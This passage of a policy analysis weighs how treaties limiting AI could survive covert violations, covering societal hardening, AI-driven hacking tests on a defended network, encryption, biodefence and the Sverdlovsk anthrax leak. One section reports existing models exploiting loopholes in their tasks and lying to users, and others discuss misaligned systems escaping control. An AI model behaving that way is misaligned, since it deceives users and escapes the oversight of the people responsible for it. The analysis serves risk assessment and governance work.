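Finke proposes a much longer first term of five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. None of the treaties Finke surveyed specified what would have to be achieved before it ended. He admits that a fixed end date would let companies prepare to expand as soon as the limits expire.

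Several short pauses would protect the leader better than one long pause, but each would have to be shorter than the last. After a first year of pausing, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, so a second pause would have to be shorter than that. A secret project that began during the first pause could also continue into the second, so governments would have to check for secret projects before every renewal.

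## Defences that would make a covert AI gain harmless

A country could try to make itself so hard to attack that a rival's secret lead in AI would achieve little. It would need software with few exploitable flaws, quick repairs, power and water systems that recover fast, protection against new diseases, and defensive AI about as strong as the rival's. Like submarines at sea, good defences would work even if nobody discovered the treaty violation, whereas sabotaging a rival's project or restarting one's own works only if somebody discovers it in time.

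Nuclear strategists often feared strong missile defences because such defences could cancel the other side's retaliation. Hardening a society against AI would prevent the harm directly, without relying on retaliation, and a hospital with secure computers threatens nobody. A country could also build most of these defences without its rival's consent, and would benefit from them even if the rival never cheated. Some defences could still worry a rival. AI-designed missile interceptors would revive the fear of losing the ability to retaliate, and secure data centres could shelter a forbidden project from sabotage.

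Political scientists call the ease of attacking compared with defending the "offence-defence balance". Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one, because they then have to arm heavily and still fight large wars. The model is about armies, and it may not apply to AI, since repairing software does not force a rival to buy more weapons. If it does apply, a half-finished effort to harden a society could be worse than it looks.

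### The main proposals

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his version d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues that people should speed up technologies that protect more than they harm, without giving more power to a central authority. He wants these technologies to work without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". Such defences suit the problem of treaty violations because they do not depend on knowing who has cheated. Buterin also doubts that slowing technology down can work forever, since whoever finds deniable ways to keep advancing will get ahead.

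The objection that Buterin, a leading advocate of defence, found most compelling is that the defences may not be ready in time. If AI matches people within three years and far surpasses them three years later, nobody will finish rebuilding the world's software and ventilation first. He therefore considers two further measures. One is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. For example, industrial AI chips might stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week.

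In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes using "adaptation buffers", the time between the first warning of a dangerous AI ability and its spread to people who would misuse it. The first model with such an ability is very expensive to build, but matching it quickly gets cheaper. Often, what first took a world-class computing cluster can be done on a gaming computer within a couple of years. Trying to keep the ability out of everyone's hands would therefore require ever more intrusive controls. Toner would use the buffer to help power and water companies rework their security, put the best models' abilities into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment.

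The buffer is shrinking for hacking. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two leading freely downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

Companies have begun to use periods of restricted access to AI models to test their defences. Cisco's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Defense* (2026) describes how the company did this with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while the developers restricted access to their most advanced models. But Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's security research group, complains that safeguards in leading models hamper teams responding to an attack, while the attackers use models without them.

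Toner's approach relies on defenders seeing a capability before attackers have it. That would work against a small hidden project that was behind the declared leaders. But if a government secretly moved ahead of everyone, its hackers would have the capability before defenders knew it existed. Toner says her argument does not apply to policies aimed at the most advanced models.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) treats adaptation as a necessary complement to limits on what AI can do. It defines resilience as a society's capacity to adapt, which is broader than any particular set of defences. A country with good engineers, spare equipment and a government able to act quickly could respond to an attack nobody had predicted. This is the most useful kind of preparation against a covert gain, because defenders do not know what the gain is. It is also the hardest kind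 to measure, so a government could not easily tell whether it had enough.

### The race between discovery and repair

Almost all software contains mistakes, and some of them let intruders in. An attacker who finds such a flaw can use it until the developer writes a repair, called a patch, and users install it. The danger from a covert AI model therefore depends on how many unpatched flaws it could find.

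In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how the balance between offence and defence changes when both sides invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Suppose, for example, that a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker can use only the flaws it finds and the defender misses, an average of 100*p*(1 − *p*). That average rises from nine flaws when *p* is 0.1 to 25 when *p* is 0.5, then falls to nine at 0.9 and about one at 0.99.

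When both sides search for flaws this thoroughly, a small covert gain adds little. If the attacker goes from finding 90 per cent of flaws to finding 95 per cent, while the defender still finds 90 per cent, the number of usable flaws rises only from 9 to 9.5 in every 100. Extra warheads bring a similarly small benefit against a large nuclear force.

The result depends on the two searches being independent. If every AI model instead finds the easiest flaws first, an attacker and a defender who each find 90 flaws will find the same 90, and the attacker can use none of them. If the attacker secretly improves and finds 95, it can use the extra five, which are its only way in. Developers train their models in similar ways, so this case is probably closer to the truth.

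Layers of protection can still offset part of the gain. If an intruder has to get through three barriers, and each has a 30 per cent chance of containing a flaw that only the covert model can find, the chance that all three contain one is less than 3 per cent. That again assumes that the flaws are independent, which they would not be if all three barriers used the same software.

Finding a flaw does no good until someone repairs it. Suppose defenders take two months on average to find each of 1,000 flaws, with the same chance of success in any month, and start a year before a rival's covert model is ready. If each repair takes one month, about four flaws will still be open when the rival begins. If each takes six months, about 50 will be open, and the defenders will already have found all but two or three of them.

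Late 2026 looks more like the second case. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux project had patched more than a thousand in a month (*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin, 2026). Three weeks later the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin, 2026). Most attackers were apparently exploiting known weaknesses that organisations had neglected to fix. This is weaker evidence about governments, whose hackers would use a new flaw sparingly and try not to be noticed.

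AI speeds up the discovery of vulnerabilities more than their repair. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official quoted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), points out that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an attack works, while defensive work often has no clear measure of success. Defenders also work on live systems, so a bad patch can shut down the business it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to approve each action, and Chismon says nobody has yet made automated defence safe enough to use without that approval. Industrial control systems take even longer to patch. *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, says many cannot install a patch within three days and advises their owners to disconnect them from the internet where they can.

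Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts that AI that finds and patches flaws during development will favour defenders, but considers the outlook less clear for existing commercial and open-source programs. Bankless, a cryptocurrency news outlet, reported in May 2026 that Buterin expects AI to help programmers write computer-checked mathematical proofs that their software behaves as intended. Such a proof would hold against a covert gain of any size, because a more capable model could not find a flaw that did not exist. But the proof would cover only the behaviour that the programmers had specified, and would not stop an employee from giving away a password.

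### The Zero Energy test

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports the best available test of AI against a well-defended network. The test used a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with SpecterOps, a security company, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Each model started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to gain control of the company's research systems.

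| OpenAI model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models invented new techniques and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks.

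AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result is a good guide to what a government could do with its own secret model, though not to what ordinary customers could do. Other limits of the test matter more here. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that the network was small, lacked patches issued since September, and had one of Windows' main password protections turned off. A misconfigured router also let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and skip the outer defences.

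The network's computers had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems were responding to the intrusion. Suppose that security staff had a 10 per cent chance of noticing and stopping the intruder in any hour. A 42.6-hour attack would then succeed about 1 per cent of the time, a 15.4-hour attack about 20 per cent, and the fastest one 57 per cent. Active defenders could therefore have stopped most of the slower attacks, but their advantage would shrink quickly as models got faster.

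The most worrying comparison for a covert AI gain is between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, successive models from one company. The same network stopped Sol every time but never stopped Astra. A government one model ahead might therefore break into networks that its rivals had tested with their own best models and believed to be safe.

Tests on real software and hardware show a more gradual change. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the success rate on the easiest challenges rose from 14 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, and on hard ones from 17 to 39 per cent. Neither model solved any challenge in the highest category, "Elite". The best-protected systems may therefore withstand one such improvement, but most hospitals and water companies do not have such systems.

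### Replacing encryption

Encryption takes longer to fix than most software because both ends of a connection have to change. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new American standards meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results. Three papers support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth describes a new attack. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded that the attack does not break the standards. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organizations to keep switching to the new standards. The Record reported that American officials urged a faster switch that same week because of separate, unpublished discoveries about the encryption now in use, though they saw no immediate and widespread threat.

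The switch to post-quantum encryption was already going to take years. In 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre gave British organizations until 2035 to complete it. A rival can record encrypted messages now and read them once it finds a way to break the encryption. If a message has to stay secret for ten years and the switch takes nine, it has to begin 19 years before anyone breaks the old encryption.

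Anthropic made public what its model had found. A government that made a similar discovery in a secret project would probably keep it secret, as Britain hid its success against Germany's Enigma machine until the 1970s. Its rivals could not patch a weakness they did not know about. They could reduce the risk by combining two unrelated kinds of encryption, so that an attacker had to break both, but nothing would protect messages the attacker had already recorded. Code-breaking is therefore one of the hardest covert gains to defend against, even though it happens entirely in software.

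### Biological defences

Some biological defences work against diseases nobody has seen before. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months, because buildings already filter their air and 60 per cent of people wear masks or stay home when a cheap sensor detects the virus.

An outbreak grows when each patient infects more than one other person on average. Suppose each patient would infect 3 others without any precautions. If clean air halves that to 1.5, and masks and staying home cut it by another 40 per cent to 0.9, the outbreak shrinks. These measures work without anyone knowing who made the virus or how. But if a covert AI helped its owner design a virus that each patient would otherwise pass to 6 others, the same measures would reduce that number only to 1.8, and the outbreak would keep growing until a vaccine was ready.

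Most of the recent evidence is about keeping biological AI tools away from people who might misuse them. In October 2026 AISI reported that developers of freely downloadable protein models could make them safer by removing dangerous data before training. This worked and left the models' other abilities largely intact, but further training might undo it. AISI also tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information, which would make restricting access to the originals less effective.

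Such controls are useful against terrorists, but they would not stop a government with a secret laboratory, which could train its own models on whatever data it liked. Protection against a state would have to come from air filters, disease monitoring, stockpiled equipment and fast vaccine production, and these take years to build.

### Defensive AI under a treaty

A treaty that limited AI would also limit the AI available to defenders. Suppose it capped hacking ability at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, and one party secretly built something like GPT-6 Astra. The honest parties would be checking their networks with a model that never broke into Zero Energy, while the cheater had one that always did.

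Defenders would have some advantages. Developers can read their own source code, which attackers often lack, and can redesign a system instead of hunting for each flaw. The honest parties could also use many more chips openly than a cheater could safely hide. AISI has found that AI agents can solve harder tasks when they use more computing power per task. A weaker model running on a hundred thousand legal chips might therefore find many of the flaws that a stronger model found on a few thousand hidden chips. Nobody has shown how far this can go, and the weaker model may never find a flaw it cannot recognize, however many attempts it makes.

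Finding a flaw to repair takes the same skill as finding one to exploit, so exempting defensive models from the treaty's limits would give a cheater a legal reason to build the forbidden model. Governments could instead let a few monitored facilities use stronger models to find flaws in important software and share the repairs. Inspectors would have to make sure that no country kept any of the flaws for itself, which would be difficult because the results would fit on a memory stick.

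### Gains that hardening would not stop

Defences work best against attacks that exploit weaknesses somebody could have removed in advance. Persuasion is harder to defend against because nobody can fix voters' susceptibility to it as they would a software flaw. Buterin points to Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users add corrections to misleading posts. It helps against false claims that people can check, but much less against a chatbot that persistently favours one side without saying anything false. A government that used its own AI to argue back might worry its citizens just as much.

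New weapons could also get around existing defences. Even if satellites spotted a new missile or drone in production, rivals could not build a defence against it until they knew what it did. Spare power stations, dispersed forces and emergency supplies would limit the damage from many kinds of attack, but would not prevent the attacks.

Hardening gives a country a margin of safety against a rival's secret lead, but doesn't slow the rival's research. Whether that margin is large enough depends on how fast AI improves. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models have since exceeded that trend. At the estimated rate, if a country's defences could cope with models that handled tasks twice as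 long as its own models could, they would withstand a secret lead of up to 4.7 months. If AI made research ten times as fast, the same defences would withstand a lead of about two weeks.

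## Accidents and misaligned systems in covert AI projects

A covert AI project could cause a catastrophe even if its government never meant to attack anyone. Its developers might lose control of a misaligned system, which pursues aims they did not intend, or an AI might do enormous damage by mistake. A leader who expects retaliation gains nothing by firing a hidden warhead, which makes the warhead harmless. But the threat of retaliation offers no protection against an AI system that acts without orders and may harm every country, including the one that built it.

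Hidden warheads can have accidents too, but a hundred of them add little to the danger from several thousand legal ones. An accidental explosion would also do most of its damage nearby, whereas an AI system that could copy itself to computers abroad might do harm anywhere.

### Estimating the risk

The yearly risk from one state's covert projects is roughly

chance that a project runs undetected × chance that it fails catastrophically

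Suppose five states each have a 2 per cent chance a year of running a covert AI project, and each project has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 5 × 0.02 × 0.10, or about 1 per cent a year. Neither probability depends on nuclear forces, so doubling the US submarine fleet would not reduce the risk.

These inputs are only illustrative. The 2 per cent could come from multiplying a 3 per cent chance that a state starts a project by the 68 per cent chance that a breakout succeeds in the main example of *Agreements Have a Clock*. The 10 per cent is within the range some experts give for AI in general, though a single secret project could be much safer or much more dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the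 chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task.

If each project's failure is independent of the others, a 1 per cent yearly risk grows to about 26 per cent over 30 years. But the projects might share a weakness. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the usual methods of controlling AI fail for everyone, and otherwise they always work, the 30-year risk is only about 9.5 per cent, because once one project has succeeded, the others are safe as well.

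A single covert AI project is enough to bring the full 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and nothing the other countries already have reduces that risk. In the earlier exchange calculation, by comparison, a hundred hidden warheads reduced a large force's ability to retaliate by 0.4 per cent.

Assured nuclear retaliation could still lower the risk indirectly, by limiting what a country could gain from an AI lead and so giving governments less reason to start a secret project. But if governments concluded that small AI violations were therefore harmless and stopped looking for them, more projects would go undetected.

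### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

A secret Soviet weapons program that violated the Biological Weapons Convention had a serious accident in 1979. The Soviet Union had signed the convention, which banned biological weapons from 1975, but kept making anthrax at Compound 19, a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines then ran for several hours.

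Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived. Most had lived or worked in a strip about four kilometres long downwind of Compound 19, and livestock died up to 50 kilometres away. Five victims from other parts of the city had attended military reserve classes next to the compound. Those classes began on Monday 2 April. Between then and the first recorded illness, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, so Meselson and his colleagues dated the leak to that day.

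America's nuclear weapons might have deterred a Soviet anthrax attack, but they were irrelevant here because no Soviet leader had decided to release the spores, and the victims were Soviet citizens.

The leak eventually helped expose the programme. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) recounts that the first report appeared that October in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring, and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, a Harvard biologist, told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported this explanation, and changed his mind only after investigating in Sverdlovsk himself. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

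Thirteen years of argument about the anthrax outbreak did not make it worse, because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. But if a covert AI project lost control of a system that could spread, its rivals might learn of the violation only from the resulting catastrophe.

One case cannot show how often such accidents happen. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* calls Sverdlovsk the only well-documented accident in an illegal state weapons programme since the convention took effect, but says there were almost certainly others.

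### A treaty that cannot afford one failure

The draft treaty by Scher and Abecassis, who work at MIRI, treats a single failure as intolerable. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons. But Scher and colleagues write that the building of a superintelligence by anyone "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They think a superintelligence built outside the agreement would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

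The draft must also prevent superintelligence from being built by accident. Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so the draft bans work that brings superintelligence closer as well as the finished system. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require inspectors to approve those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The draft treats unauthorized training beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's stated purpose.

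If there were credible evidence of such an attempt, any party could sabotage the project or, as a last resort, bomb it. The other parties would agree in advance not to retaliate. Assured retaliation makes hidden warheads harmless, but it is an obstacle to this scheme because it also protects a reckless nuclear power's data centres, which rivals may be afraid to attack. It would be hard to trust a government to keep its promise not to retaliate after its data centres had been destroyed.

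Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful, because they think the danger gives states a reason to comply. They start by assuming, as people who want to race do, that superintelligence could overwhelm the strongest armed forces. If it could, a state that lost control of its own system would be unable to defend itself. Such an advantage would also require progress too fast for rivals to match, which would leave little time to work out how to control each new system. They do not estimate how likely loss of control is, but argue that anyone who expects a decisive advantage should also expect a high risk of it.

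### Misbehaviour in existing models

Existing models give some reason to take the risk seriously. In 2025, Scher and colleagues noted that models exploited loopholes in their tasks and lied to users, even though developers had tried hard to prevent this. Users could also bypass a model's restrictions fairly easily by wording their requests carefully.

Scher and colleagues trace the problem to the way developers build these systems. An automated training process sets the hundreds of billions of numbers, or more, that determine what a model does. Engineers do not write its rules line by line. Nobody can be sure why a model made a particular choice, or how it would act in a situation unlike its training.

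These models' failures show that developers can try hard and still not get the behaviour they want. A covert project with a similar model would have to find the same problems by itself. None of these models caused a catastrophe, and their failures do not show how likely a much more capable system would be to cause one.

### The violator's own fear of catastrophe

A government would not start a secret project that it expected to destroy its own country. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a game in which two states each get a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build superintelligence. If only one builds it, that state gets 2, instead of the 10 it would have got by holding back, and the other gets 0. A state in this game does better by holding back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. Even quite poor monitoring could provide that much reassurance.

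In *Agreements Have a Clock*, by contrast, undetected cheating leaves a country better off than complying. The difference comes mainly from the assumed danger. Gan gives a lone secret project a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 10 per cent if both countries pause. If the cheater put its own risk above 34 per cent and nothing else changed, it would be better off complying even with no monitoring.

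A government holds back from a secret project because of its own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. Suppose the true risk is 40 per cent, but each of five governments independently has a 20 per cent chance of estimating it at less than 34 per cent. There is then a 67 per cent chance that at least one of them thinks a secret project is worthwhile. The government that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to cheat, and is also likely to take the fewest precautions.

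Fear of a rival can also outweigh fear of an accident. In another example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance that their own superintelligence would escape control and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they do not. They consider Chinese domination as bad as losing control, so they build one. This could be a terrible choice for humanity as a whole. If a Chinese system also had a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, waiting would carry only a 2 per cent risk of an escape, compared with 10 per cent from building. A treaty could change the leaders' decision by lowering their estimate of the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 per cent.

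The Soviet response to Sverdlovsk is discouraging. Yeltsin, the region's Communist Party chief at the time, said that the head of the KGB had asked the defence minister to scrap the production facilities, but that the laboratories moved to another region. According to Wampler and Blanton, Moscow also built a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Scientists there produced a strain of anthrax three times as lethal, and the plant could make an estimated 300 tons of spores in 220 days.

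The Soviet anthrax case shows that a government may continue violating a treaty after the violation has killed dozens of its own people. It is weaker evidence about a danger that would also kill the leaders. Soviet leaders could reasonably expect to survive another leak, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence might kill everyone. But this danger would deter leaders from a covert AI project only if they believed in it before the first accident.

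### Whether governments agree on the danger

An agreement to limit AI would not prove that governments fear the same thing. Finke assumes that the parties would take AI about as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s. He notes that many leading AI figures in the United States and China signed a 2023 statement comparing the two dangers, but those people do not decide whether their governments run secret projects. President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or more. No AI crisis has similarly frightened national leaders.

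Governments might also sign an AI treaty for reasons other than fear of losing control. Besides uncontrolled systems, Finke mentions engineered pandemics, military AI that undermines deterrence, and unemployment. A government that signed mainly to stop a rival's military AI might see little danger in its own secret project. It would want others to obey the limits, but fear of losing control would not keep it from breaking them.

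Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt AI development. They want the threat of force to deter governments that wrongly expect to benefit from a recklessly built superintelligence. This threat can deter leaders who do not believe such a project is dangerous, but only if they think somebody will find it.

### Safety work in secret

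Secrecy probably makes a project more dangerous, because its developers can consult fewer people. At Sverdlovsk, the Soviet military did not even tell local health authorities what had happened. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that those authorities could have saved more lives if they had known. On 11 April, nine days after the leak, doctors confirmed that the disease was anthrax. At least 14 people had already died, according to the dates that Meselson and colleagues collected.

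Outside inspectors might have noticed poor procedures before the accident, but a government hiding a violation could not invite them in. Secrecy did not obviously cause the leak itself, since a legal vaccine factory could also forget to replace a filter.

A covert AI project could have its own government's experts check its safety measures, but they might hesitate to recommend a delay because they work for the same government.

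The managers of a covert project would also be in a hurry, because the longer it runs, the more chances monitors have to find it. Each month of safety testing therefore adds to the risk of exposure. If secrecy and haste doubled the chance of catastrophe per project from 10 to 20 per cent, the yearly risk in the five-state example would rise from 1 to 2 per cent.

A secret project has some safety advantages. It has no customers waiting for a product, and its developers might keep their system off the internet to avoid discovery, which would also make it harder for the system to escape. They could also read safety research published in other countries. These could outweigh the drawbacks in a patient, well-run project, but a government trying to gain a decisive advantage before its rivals can respond is unlikely to be patient.

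Even if a government does not fear the AI it is building in secret, fear among the staff could expose the project. Scher and colleagues suggest that people working on an illegal project may worry about superintelligence themselves, and their draft would offer asylum to those who reported the project and to their families. If each of 200 employees independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one did would be 87 per cent.

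The Soviet experience suggests that the real odds could be much lower. According to Hoffman (2010), Soviet leaders debated how to cover up the biological programme and rebuffed Western protests even after a defection in 1989, 14 years after the ban took effect. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016) note in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* that the 1979 accident revealed the continuing anthrax programme and its scale.

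### Small projects

A covert project that stays well below the capability of existing AI systems is unlikely to cause a new kind of catastrophe. Developers have already run systems of that strength, and their failures are at least partly known. Even MIRI's draft would allow training runs below 10²² operations without approval. An uncontrolled system at that level could still damage computer networks, but defences against deliberate misuse would also limit this harm.

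However, such a project would gain its government very little. The violations most worth committing are those that produce a system more capable than anyone else has, and nobody can predict from experience how such a system will behave. Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI improves gradually, a lead is less decisive and developers have more time to learn how to control each system, while very fast improvement makes a secret project both more tempting and more dangerous.

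A powerful project can also look small. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a violator could divide one large training run among several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Dividing the run would not make the finished system any safer.

Better algorithms would also make small projects more dangerous over time, and a single discovery can bring a sudden jump in efficiency. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required about sevenfold, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, but it acknowledges that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to AI unnoticed.

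The exemption for small projects is therefore reasonable at any given moment, but inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved. They would also need to know about progress that a cheater was trying to hide.

### Comparison with open development

Without a treaty, companies and governments would openly build far more dangerous systems than a few cheaters could build in secret. In one simulation in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if two countries race from the start and 2.3 per cent if both complete a 36-month pause. These figures depend on assumed risks, but racing is plausibly riskier than pausing, because two large competing projects would probably be more dangerous than an occasional hidden one with fewer chips.

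A ban could increase the risk of a catastrophe by leading developers to work in secret. Suppose an open project has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a hidden one has a 10 per cent chance. The ban would increase the total risk only if more than half of the affected projects continued in secret. That seems unlikely for projects that need tens of thousands of chips, though it might happen if far fewer chips became enough.

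The comparison is a good argument for having a treaty even if some states cheat, but it gives little reason to ignore the cheating, because a treaty that caught more hidden projects would be even safer.

Scher and colleagues say that leaders who suspect a covert project may have to choose between living with that risk and leaving the agreement to build superintelligence themselves. Restarting their own development might help if they mainly fear that the rival will win, but if they fear that the rival will lose control of its AI, it would add a second dangerous project. In Gan's illustrative payoffs, that would raise the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 40 per cent.
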